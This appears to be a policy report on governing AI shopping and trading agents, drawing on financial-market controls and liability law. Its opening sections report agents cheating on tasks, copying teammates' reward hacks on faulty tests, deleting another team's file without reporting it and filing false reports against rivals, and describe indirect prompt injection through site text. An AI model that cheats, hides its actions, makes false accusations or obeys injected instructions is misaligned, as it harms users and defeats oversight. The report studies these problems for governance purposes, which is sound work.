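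Researchers have done much more work on rules that come from whoever sets the task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the range, cheated in 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, which is close to the problem of outsiders, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

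A clear ban can reduce cheating but does not always prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent once the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, though the warnings increased it in four models. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran similar tests without prompting any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute treats its figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

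An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents get away with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. With the model Vaid used most, 7 per cent of agents working alone broke this rule, compared with 94 per cent when the team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

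Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying, but 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat. A warning from an honest agent worked well when the record had not yet labelled the cheat (20 per cent still cheated) but poorly when the record showed it as accepted (82 per cent). If agents on a marketplace behave the same way, those that would otherwise have followed a rule could soon stop once they see the marketplace fail to enforce it. This is a guess, because Vaid tested only programming teams.

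In each of these tests, the rule came with the task, from the party the agent was working for, so the results don't measure whether agents obey terms set by anyone else. An agent that breaks its own user's rules is unlikely to obey eBay's, but one that follows them may still ignore eBay's, particularly if its user wants the purchase made. GPT-6.2 Astra's result of 0.8 per cent is therefore reassuring mainly for its own users.

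### Letting agents police each other

If some agents will break the rules anyway, a platform could ask the others to report them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulations where agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake. Every agent's prompt contained the rules, some adapted from real ones such as Meta's advertising standards. Half the agents were bad actors, which the researchers had either prompted to win aggressively or trained on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice.

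At first, any report removed the accused agent from the simulation. Agents trained on bad material broke the rules more often, as expected, but they also filed false reports to get rid of competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. Among the marketers and chatbots, the system removed honest agents almost as fast as the badly trained ones.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reputation as a reporter, R = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v is the number of its reports that proved valid and f the number that proved false. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's R to a suspicion score for the accused, and when the score reaches 2/3, a small AI model checks the accused's recent conduct. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from a known liar is not.

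An agent could still protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. To prevent this, Ye and Steinhardt made each false report count more than the last. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on. If k is 3 and an agent has filed ten valid and ten false reports, its reputation under the simple formula is 12/23, or about 0.52. With the rising penalty it is 12/178, or about 0.07, and the system largely ignores the agent.

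This version came first or second among five systems in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and bad actor, but it isn't ready for a real marketplace. A clever agent might fool the model that checks reports, and the researchers did not test for this. Reputation also means little if a banned agent can return under a new name, as the ticket broker with 49 accounts for one concert could have done. The platform would therefore need signed identification or some other lasting identity.

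### The risk of obeying strangers

A serious objection to all such rules is that an agent that obeys whatever text it reads is open to prompt injection, while an agent that ignores such text can't be governed by rules written for it to read. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes the indirect form of this attack as instructions placed in content that an agent retrieves. Apart from its honest purpose, llama.cpp's message to agents looks just like this. A seller could use nearly the same sentence to make shopping agents remove a competitor from their lists.

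Marro and colleagues reply that agents should treat a permissions file as untrusted, keep its rules separate from the user's task and check them against the user's wishes. Their stronger answer is that the browser program applies the resource rules and accepts only a fixed set of actions and limits. A hidden sentence telling the agent to send its user's card number somewhere would therefore have no effect in a resource rule, but it would reach the model if it were in a guideline.

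Developers could reduce that danger by letting a stranger's text restrict an agent but never give it new tasks. The agent would accept "do not contribute here" from llama.cpp, but not the instruction to rewrite its memory. It would also take rules only from the site's official file and apply them only on that site, so a seller could not invent a rule in the middle of a negotiation. Restrictions can still do harm. A shop could forbid agents to read its bad reviews, for example, and an agent that obeyed without telling its user would help the shop at the user's expense.

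Better defences against injection would also let agents read strangers' rules more safely. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports on a safeguard for agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded against it in one set of tests. In another, agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with separate safeguards on each agent. The loss is small, but resisting an attacker's instructions is a different skill from recognising which of a stranger's rules an agent should follow.

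For now, the most dependable rules are those that software can apply without the model's judgement, and they cover clicks, forms and rates better than they cover honesty in a negotiation. They also work only if the developer's software checks them. Marro and colleagues hope that the makers of common agent software will turn these checks on by default, so that ignoring a site's file takes a deliberate decision. A user who runs her own agent could still turn them off.

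## How financial markets bind trading algorithms to common rules

A trader on a stock exchange can't turn off every check on her program, because her broker runs some of them on its own computers before her orders reach the market. Rival firms' programs have traded with each other under checks like these for decades, too fast for a person to approve each order. Most of these firms have no contract with one another, like the developers of two AI agents that meet on a marketplace.

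### How two strangers come under one rulebook

Suppose a pension fund's program sells 100 shares and a hedge fund's program buys them. The funds have no contract with each other and probably never learn each other's names. But each fund must either be a member of the exchange or send its orders through a broker that is, and every member has agreed to the exchange's rulebook. A clearing house then becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so neither fund depends on the other to pay.

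If the hedge fund's program floods the exchange with junk orders, the exchange can fine or suspend the fund's broker, and the broker can cut off the fund. The broker will want to, because it could otherwise lose its membership and with it most of its business. In the camera sale, by contrast, the seller could complain about developer A only through a chain of people with little reason to help her.

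Public law supports the contract. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to have controls for complying with "regulatory requirements", which it defines to include exchanges' own rules as well as federal law. A broker without controls to keep its customers within the exchange's rules therefore breaks federal law too.

The law also restricts the exchanges themselves. American exchanges must file rule changes with the SEC and, with some exceptions, admit any registered broker that applies. Amazon writes its own Agent Terms without oversight from such a regulator, and it can block Comet while promoting its own shopping assistant.

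### Checks before an order leaves the broker

Some brokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without checking the orders first. The SEC ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5. The rule covers brokers that trade for themselves and those that give customers direct access (SEC, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, 2010).

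The broker must have automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit that the broker set in advance. The controls must also stop an order that appears to be a mistake because its price or size is out of range or it duplicates an earlier order. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

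A broker has little freedom to transfer these duties by contract. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that a broker may assign specific regulatory controls to a customer only if the customer is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. AI companies' terms, by contrast, can make ordinary users responsible for agents they have no means of testing.

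### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in close detail.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones. To buy 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each and then stop. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

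In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the flag and ran Power Peg, which kept sending out smaller orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million.

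Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. After the opening, senior employees saw positions pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block orders. While trying to fix the fault, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

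Knight lacked two of the controls that the rule required. It checked orders before they entered the router but had no adequate check on orders leaving it, such as comparing them with the orders that came in. It also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically stop new orders. Either control could have ended the episode early. The SEC thought that a second check of the installation could have prevented it.

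Knight believed that it complied with the rule. Its compliance department had reviewed the controls in 2011 and found them sufficient, but the review mostly consisted of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also broke the rule in its paperwork. Its written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong, and its chief executive certified in 2012 only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. An earlier mistake with test data had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and it fixed only that fault.

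Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of Knight's trading loss, which hurt the firm far more. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to honour nearly all the rest. It needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with another trading firm the following July. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have while others got better ones.

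### Testing, alerts and kill switches in the EU

The EU puts duties directly on firms that run trading algorithms and on firms that give others access to a market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* of 19 July 2016, known as RTS 6, sets out the details and has applied since January 2018. Most of its controls would have been somewhat relevant to a failure like Knight's.

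| Control | What RTS 6 requires | Bearing on a failure like Knight's |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test new or substantially changed algorithms away from the live market, and check that they work with the exchange's systems | Could miss a server that never received the tested code |
| Launch limits | Set limits in advance on instruments, orders, positions and venues | Would have kept the first day small, if the limits blocked orders |
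| Order limits | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and cap the number of messages | Each small order could pass, but the message cap might not |
| Repeat throttle | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeats until a named person restarts it | The most direct remedy for a program that can't stop |
| Monitoring | Send staff an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading | Knight's monitoring tool sent no alerts |
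| Kill switch | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Would have halted the losses, but not reversed completed trades |

A firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can use its kill switch on the right orders. Separate EU rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, which lets investigators put different firms' orders in sequence.

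RTS 6 also makes a firm that buys software from someone else "fully responsible" for its own obligations, and requires it to know enough about the product to meet them. A broker must investigate a client before giving it direct access, and the client's orders must always pass through limits that the broker sets and only the broker can change. If the client passes its access on to customers, the broker must be able to tell their orders apart but need not know who they are. An agent platform could use the same compromise to cut off one misbehaving user without learning the names of the others.

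### India's tags for retail algorithms

India has the closest parallel to consumer AI agents, because many ordinary investors there use trading programs from outside vendors. In February 2025 the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out a framework for this kind of trading in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*.

SEBI regulates the vendors through brokers rather than directly. It makes the broker the principal and the vendor its agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The broker may deal only with exchange-approved vendors and must handle all complaints about them. A broker is therefore responsible for a developer even if that developer has signed nothing with the investor's counterparty.

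In India, each trading algorithm needs the exchange's permission, and every order it sends carries an identifier that the exchange issues. The exchange can use that identifier to shut down one algorithm without suspending the broker's other customers. *SEBI Algo Trading Rules and Regulations in India*, a guide from the broker FYERS, says that an order without a valid identifier will not go through. Agents on the web, by contrast, can leave out signed identification.

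Investors who write their own programs face lighter rules. According to Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You*, they need to register a strategy only if it sends more than ten orders a second to an exchange, and can use a generic identifier below that rate. They may share the strategy only with close family.

SEBI is stricter about "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user can't see. The vendor must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. Most AI agents would count as black boxes, and it is hard to say whether a model provider's update to the underlying model would count as a change of logic.

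SEBI first set the framework to start on 1 August 2025, then postponed it to 1 October. On 30 September, it gave brokers that weren't ready a series of interim deadlines because most had asked for more time (SEBI, 2025). The framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026 (Firstpost, *STT hike, algo curbs, buyback tax*, 2026).

By November brokers could exploit an exception for "tech-savvy" clients. The broker Angel One tells customers that retail algorithms must run on the broker's server, but that tech-savvy clients may run their own from a registered internet address. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported on 22 November that the National Stock Exchange (NSE) had warned brokers and vendors against passing ordinary investors off as tech-savvy. Tech-savvy clients must sign an undertaking that they qualify, and give up the exchange's complaints process for losses caused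 by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get the undertaking may pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000 (a little over $1,000), so omissions beyond the 20th client add nothing to the penalty.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Each of these controls applies to a single firm, customer or algorithm, but the flash crash of 6 May 2010 came from the way many programs reacted to each other.

A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of American shares, to protect itself against a fall in the market. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The investor gave the job to an algorithm, which sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price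 (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

Selling more only when the market is busier is less cautious than it seems, because a market can get busier without gaining any real buyers. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders buy those and immediately resell them to one another, volume might reach 200,000. The algorithm then sells 18,000, although nobody wants to hold more contracts than before.

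In the flash crash of May 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds or less, absorbed an algorithm's first sales of E-Mini futures, and the algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official findings on what followed. The futures fell about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m., and then the high-frequency firms passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth, like a "hot potato". Other traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to shares. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 down, MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported.

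Checks like those in Rule 15c3-5 would probably have allowed all of this trading. The seller had a genuine reason to sell and could afford to, and the high-frequency firms took only small positions. No broker could have seen the loop from its own customers' orders alone.

Some people in the industry doubted the official account, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. American prosecutors took five years to charge Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, even though the market is one of the best recorded in the world. They accused him of placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed is disputed.

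### Halts and cancelled trades

An automatic five-second pause helped to stop the crash in the futures market. The exchange's system suspended trading in the E-Mini at 2.45 p.m., when it detected that further sales would push the price down too far. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. A halt can break a loop that no participant caused alone, because it stops everyone at once.

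American regulators and exchanges then extended the idea. Individual shares now have price bands, and trading in a share pauses if it stays stuck at the edge of its band. The whole stock market stops if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds, and traders who couldn't get a price for a fund's holdings struggled to price the fund itself.

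Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the flash crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, some of them at a cent a share. Both brokers in a trade have accepted the rulebook that gives the exchange this power, so it doesn't need to prove a mistake in court. Cancellations can harm a trader who bought in the panic and resold, because the exchange may cancel only one of the two trades. The official report on the crash found that uncertainty over cancellations could make firms less willing to trade at the times when their trading is most needed.

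### What happened to Regulation AT

The CFTC proposed more detailed rules for the futures markets, called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), in December 2015. It narrowed the proposal in November 2016 and withdrew it in July 2020 by three votes to two. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) gives the reasons for the withdrawal.

Regulation AT would have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC even though they held no customers' money. These firms would have had to give the CFTC their source code on request, without a subpoena, and install specified controls. Exchanges and brokers would also have needed controls. Trading firms and exchanges objected to nearly all of it, especially the source code requirement, and complained that the layers of checks would duplicate each other.

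Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, argued that the proposal would have frozen a list of controls as they stood in 2015, even though trading volumes had since grown by more than half. He thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did and could update their rules faster.

The CFTC adopted three principles in place of Regulation AT in December 2020 and published them the following month in *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading. They must also run their own checks on every electronic order before it trades and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its measures are reasonable.

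One commissioner, Rostin Behnam, asked whether the principles differed materially from the status quo, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC proposes new risk principles for electronic trading* (2020). His question was reasonable, since Tarbert himself observed that exchanges had already developed rules that fitted the principles. Another commissioner, Dan Berkovitz, called them "a circumscribed but important first step", according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2020).

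Tarbert's objection to a fixed list is less persuasive against a rule like RTS 6, which specifies the kinds of control but lets each firm set most of the numbers. RTS 6 has lasted nearly nine years. His confidence in exchanges also depends on a regulator that can inspect them and revoke their licences, and online marketplaces have no such regulator.

### Whether the controls reduced harm

Nobody has tested whether the controls work by running an experiment on similar markets with and without them. Tarbert pointed out that electronic markets stayed open through the Covid-19 lockdowns and record volatility, while traditional trading floors had to close. This is evidence in favour of electronic trading, and perhaps of the existing safeguards, but it doesn't show how much was due to the rules and how much to firms' own caution after they watched Knight nearly fail.

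A large error made with the controls in place is a better test of them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. According to the British regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices briefly fell. The controls prevented most of the potential loss, but the regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million for the serious gap that remained.

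Market rules have a weaker record of governing how algorithms interact. In October 2026 the NSE's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed algorithms for turmoil in India's closing auction, as Lai (2026) reported in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*. He wanted traders to retrain their programs instead of asking SEBI to change the auction. An identifier can show which program sent an order, but it doesn't prevent many properly tagged programs from responding badly to the same event.

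IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026) reports that SEBI is finalising AI guidelines with standards for accountability, kill switches and human oversight.

### What would carry over to AI agents

The system depends on every order reaching the exchange through a member, because this makes the member's checks unavoidable. Meta's business interface for WhatsApp controls access in a similar way, since every assistant needs an account to use it. A shopping website is different because an agent in the customer's own browser uses the same pages as the customer. A marketplace could require agents to order through a special interface, but it would still have to recognise agents that used the ordinary website instead.

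Financial markets also have an obvious party to put in charge, the broker, which knows the customer, sees every order and can stop it. No company has quite that position in the camera sale. The model provider reads the messages but may never see the payment, and a card network sees only the payment. The marketplace sees more than either, though only on its own site. India makes a supervised company responsible for the vendors it admits, and that approach could still work for a marketplace or payment network that approves agent developers. The marketplace or network would need to be paid for the risk, and it might admit only large developers.

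Financial markets' record-keeping would be fairly easy to copy within one platform. A marketplace can log both agents' messages and orders against a single clock, with an identifier for each agent, and use the log to settle a dispute or suspend a faulty version of an agent. When agents call each other directly, each side has only its own log, and no neutral party holds a copy.

Capital requirements would be harder to apply to the developers of AI agents. Brokers must hold minimum capital, and clearing houses collect deposits against possible losses, so there is usually money to pay for a mistake. A start-up that sells a shopping agent may have very little. A marketplace could ask for a deposit proportional to what the developer's agents spend each day. This would be modest for agents that buy cameras, but it could still keep hobbyists out.

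The largest difference is in what the programs can do. A stock order contains little more than a share, a quantity, a price and whether to buy or sell, so software can check it against a few numbers. Some of what shopping agents do is just as simple. A limit on quantity would catch the order for 101 two-packs of dog food, and a price collar could hold the camera sale for the seller's approval once her agent had agreed to half the asking price. But a used camera has no recent trading price to check against, as a share does, only the price the seller hopes to get. And no numerical limit will catch an agent that falsely tells the seller that someone else has offered the same model for less.

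Trading halts might be worth copying before anyone needs them. If thousands of agents selling the same camera run on similar AI models and automatically undercut one another, a marketplace could pause price changes for that camera and ask the sellers whether they intended such low prices. Nobody could call such a pause across the open web, because no company runs all the places where the agents trade.

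## Whether the terms reduce harm or move the loss

When an agent's mistaken order goes through, someone has to pay for it. Proskauer's attorneys imagine a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose agent buys a pair from the UK for £250. The shop has done nothing wrong, and under UETA the order probably binds the user. She can try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but her chances depend mainly on the developer's terms of service.

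### Clauses that put the loss on the user

Developers and model providers use four kinds of clause to keep such losses away from themselves.

| Clause | What it provides | Effect on the shoe buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The agent's acts count as the user's own | She can't tell the developer that the order wasn't hers |
| Disclaimer | The company makes no promise about accuracy or fitness | Overspending may not breach the developer's contract with her |
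| Cap | Damages can't exceed a fixed sum or recent fees | Little for shoes, but a lot if an agent ruins a business |
| Indemnity | The user repays the company for outsiders' claims | If the shop sues the developer, she may have to cover the bill |

Proskauer's attorneys found disclaimers and indemnities in the terms of early AI devices that act for their owners. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the larger of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year. Business customers also had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims. Anthropic uses an attribution clause, which makes users responsible for what their agents do in browsers.

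Pandit and colleagues found very similar clauses in the terms of six chat services: ChatGPT, Claude, two from large technology companies (Gemini and Copilot), and two from newer companies outside the United States (DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat). Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service's terms, which ran to 21 documents in all. One of the readers, who had experience with legal terms, settled the 86 disagreements. All six services made users liable for both inputs and outputs, particularly if a third party complained. None accepted liability for outputs or promised their accuracy.

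Clauses like these are harsher on an agent's user than on a chatbot's, because an agent may spend the user's money before the user sees anything, while a chatbot's user can check a wrong answer before relying on it.

Users sometimes lose money even when nothing has malfunctioned. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents negotiated consumer sales with each other, and users with weaker agents lost significant sums to users with stronger ones. If the buyer's agent in the camera sale just bargains better, the seller has no error to complain about and has to accept the poor price.

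### A loss of $4,000 a month

Suppose a shopping agent places 100,000 orders a month and 1 in 2,000 goes wrong, at a loss of $80 each. The 50 bad orders add up to a loss of $4,000 a month. The developer could halve the errors by spending $1,000 a month on better checks. The checks would save $2,000 a month, so they are worth buying, but whether the developer buys them depends on who bears the loss.

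| Who bears the loss | Developer's cost without checks | Developer's cost with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Users | $0 | $1,000 |
| Developer | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Users, shops and developer, a third each | $1,333 | $1,667 |

A clause that puts the loss on users removes the developer's financial reason to buy the checks, and users keep losing $4,000 a month. If the developer is liable, it buys the checks, and the combined cost of errors and checks falls to $3,000. Splitting the loss equally three ways doesn't work here, because the developer would spend $1,000 to save itself $667. It needs to bear more than half the loss for the checks to save it more than they cost.

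Competition could in principle solve this without liability, since users should prefer a safer agent. But the average loss is only 4 cents an order, and a user who places ten orders a month would have an order go wrong about once in 17 years, so she can't judge the error rate from experience. Published error rates or pooled reviews would help, but a developer with a poor record has little reason to publish it.

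Users can prevent some errors by writing clear instructions, but they would have less reason to do so if the developer repaid every mistake. They could also confirm each order. At ten seconds per order, this would take them about 278 hours a month together and save at most $4,000, or roughly $14 an hour. Confirmation is therefore a good safeguard for expensive orders but not for cheap ones like dog food. A sensible contract might make the developer pay when the agent exceeds a clear limit, as it did with the shoes, and the user pay when her request was ambiguous.

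The party that bears the loss must also be able to pay. Suppose a small developer with $500,000 in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each month of a fault that would cost others $5 million. The expected loss to others is $5,000 a month. Even if the developer were fully liable, it couldn't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss would be only $500 a month, and it would not pay $1,000 a month to remove the risk.

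Shifting a loss therefore reduces harm only if whoever bears it can prevent it and afford to pay for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, which would divide liability among the people who design, deploy and use agents, based on each person's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and resources to remedy it afterwards. Prevention can be indirect. Stockbrokers, for example, are responsible for their customers' orders and can cut a customer off.

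### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

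Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

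Air Canada was the right party to bear the loss because it could correct the chatbot and could easily afford the damages. It had told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could fix the chatbot.

Disclaimers may still protect companies after *Moffatt*. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which contains its conditions for passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms. Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof, so he did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. His decision does not bind courts. Because Moffatt sued the company that ran the chatbot, Rivers also did not decide what such a company could recover from the software's developer.

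The result might have been different if the customer had also used an agent. Rivers thought Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, but a customer's agent could have read both pages in seconds, and an airline might argue that it should have noticed the contradiction.

### Rights that a company's terms can't remove

If a shopper makes a mistake in an order and the shop's automated system gives her no chance to correct it, section 10 of UETA lets her cancel the order, and the shop's terms can't remove that right. The drafters wanted to encourage shops to add a confirmation screen, which costs little and prevents such mistakes.

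That right does not help a user whose own agent made the mistake, but another part of section 10 might. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* contains a typical version. If two parties agreed on a security procedure to catch errors and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. The drafters meant this to cover machines' errors as well.

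Suppose the dog food shop had agreed to query any agent's order for more than ten packs. If it then shipped the 101 two-packs without asking, the user would have a good argument for cancelling. A marketplace could write such a check into its terms for both buyers' and sellers' agents, and the contract would then prevent losses. But section 10 governs the user's dealings with the shop, not the developer's disclaimer, which is part of a different contract.

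European consumer law can prevent the disclaimer itself from binding consumers. Under a 1993 directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including some that limit a consumer's rights over inadequate service or let the supplier alter the service without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues argue that the chat services' terms fit both descriptions. They go further with DeepSeek's term applying only Chinese law to EU consumers, which they call unfair.

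These are the researchers' arguments, not court rulings. The directive also protects only consumers, so a woman who sells cameras as a business and runs her own selling agent would need some other legal protection. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is grossly unfair and that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. But they decide this case by case, and few people would sue a developer over a purchase as small as a pair of shoes.

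### Chargebacks

Card customers have an easier remedy, the chargeback, in which they dispute a payment with the bank that issued the card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the issuing bank generally bears the initial cost of an unauthorised payment. The bank can then pass the loss to the shop's bank, and ultimately to the shop, unless there is enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment. The law firm asks how a shop could produce that evidence when an agent placed the order.

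Visa has since put more responsibility on cardholders. Its rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for companies that offer purchasing agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells chargeback services. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a clause that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The same rules require defined payment instructions, so the shoe buyer could cite her $100 limit. But TinyFish found no category in public dispute guides for evidence about whether an agent had followed its instructions.

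The agent's developer largely avoids liability when a customer disputes a purchase. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that no card-network rule makes the agent platform liable. In an ordinary online dispute, the shop bears the loss unless it wins, although some authenticated payments shift liability for fraud to the issuing bank. The dispute also counts towards the ratios that Visa and Mastercard use to monitor merchants, even if another company's guarantee repays the shop.

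If chargebacks moved the $4,000 in the example from users to shops, the developer would still have no direct reason to buy its checks. A shop can question unusual quantities, but it can't fix someone else's agent. It could refuse orders from that agent, which would give the developer an indirect reason to improve it. But a shop that can't tell agents apart may also turn away reliable ones.

Shops cause some of these disputes and can prevent them. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page gave a nightly rate, stated that it included a mandatory charge, and did not mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could not determine from the page whether the stay was affordable. Of the 330 online stores they assessed, only 18 published enough information for an agent to work out the total. If the final bill exceeds the budget, the dispute may depend on what the page displayed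 at the time, and only the agent has a record of that. Making the shop pay then would encourage it to publish the total.

The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents. A card network could be well suited to bear the loss, because it can afford it and could refuse to register a careless developer's agents. But Chargeflow notes that American Express promises to protect cardholders without stating how it will treat merchants, so it might still pass the cost to them.

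Businesses that pay by bank transfer have less protection. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a bank and its business customer may agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company that gives an agent its banking credentials could therefore bear the loss if the agent pays the wrong supplier.

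### Why contracts leave out losses to outsiders

A developer and its user can divide only their own losses. Suppose each bad order in the example also costs the shop $30 in handling, and the checks cost $2,500 a month instead of $1,000. Halving the errors would then save users $2,000 and shops $750, a total of $2,750, which is more than the checks cost. But the shops' savings don't count in the bargain between user and developer. Users would pay at most $2,000 for the checks, so even a perfectly informed user and developer would agree to skip them.

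The shop at least has a contract with the buyer, but other outsiders have less to rely on. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables. If nobody has guaranteed a payment and the person behind the bot doesn't turn up, the restaurant may have no one to pursue except the bot's developer, if it can identify them.

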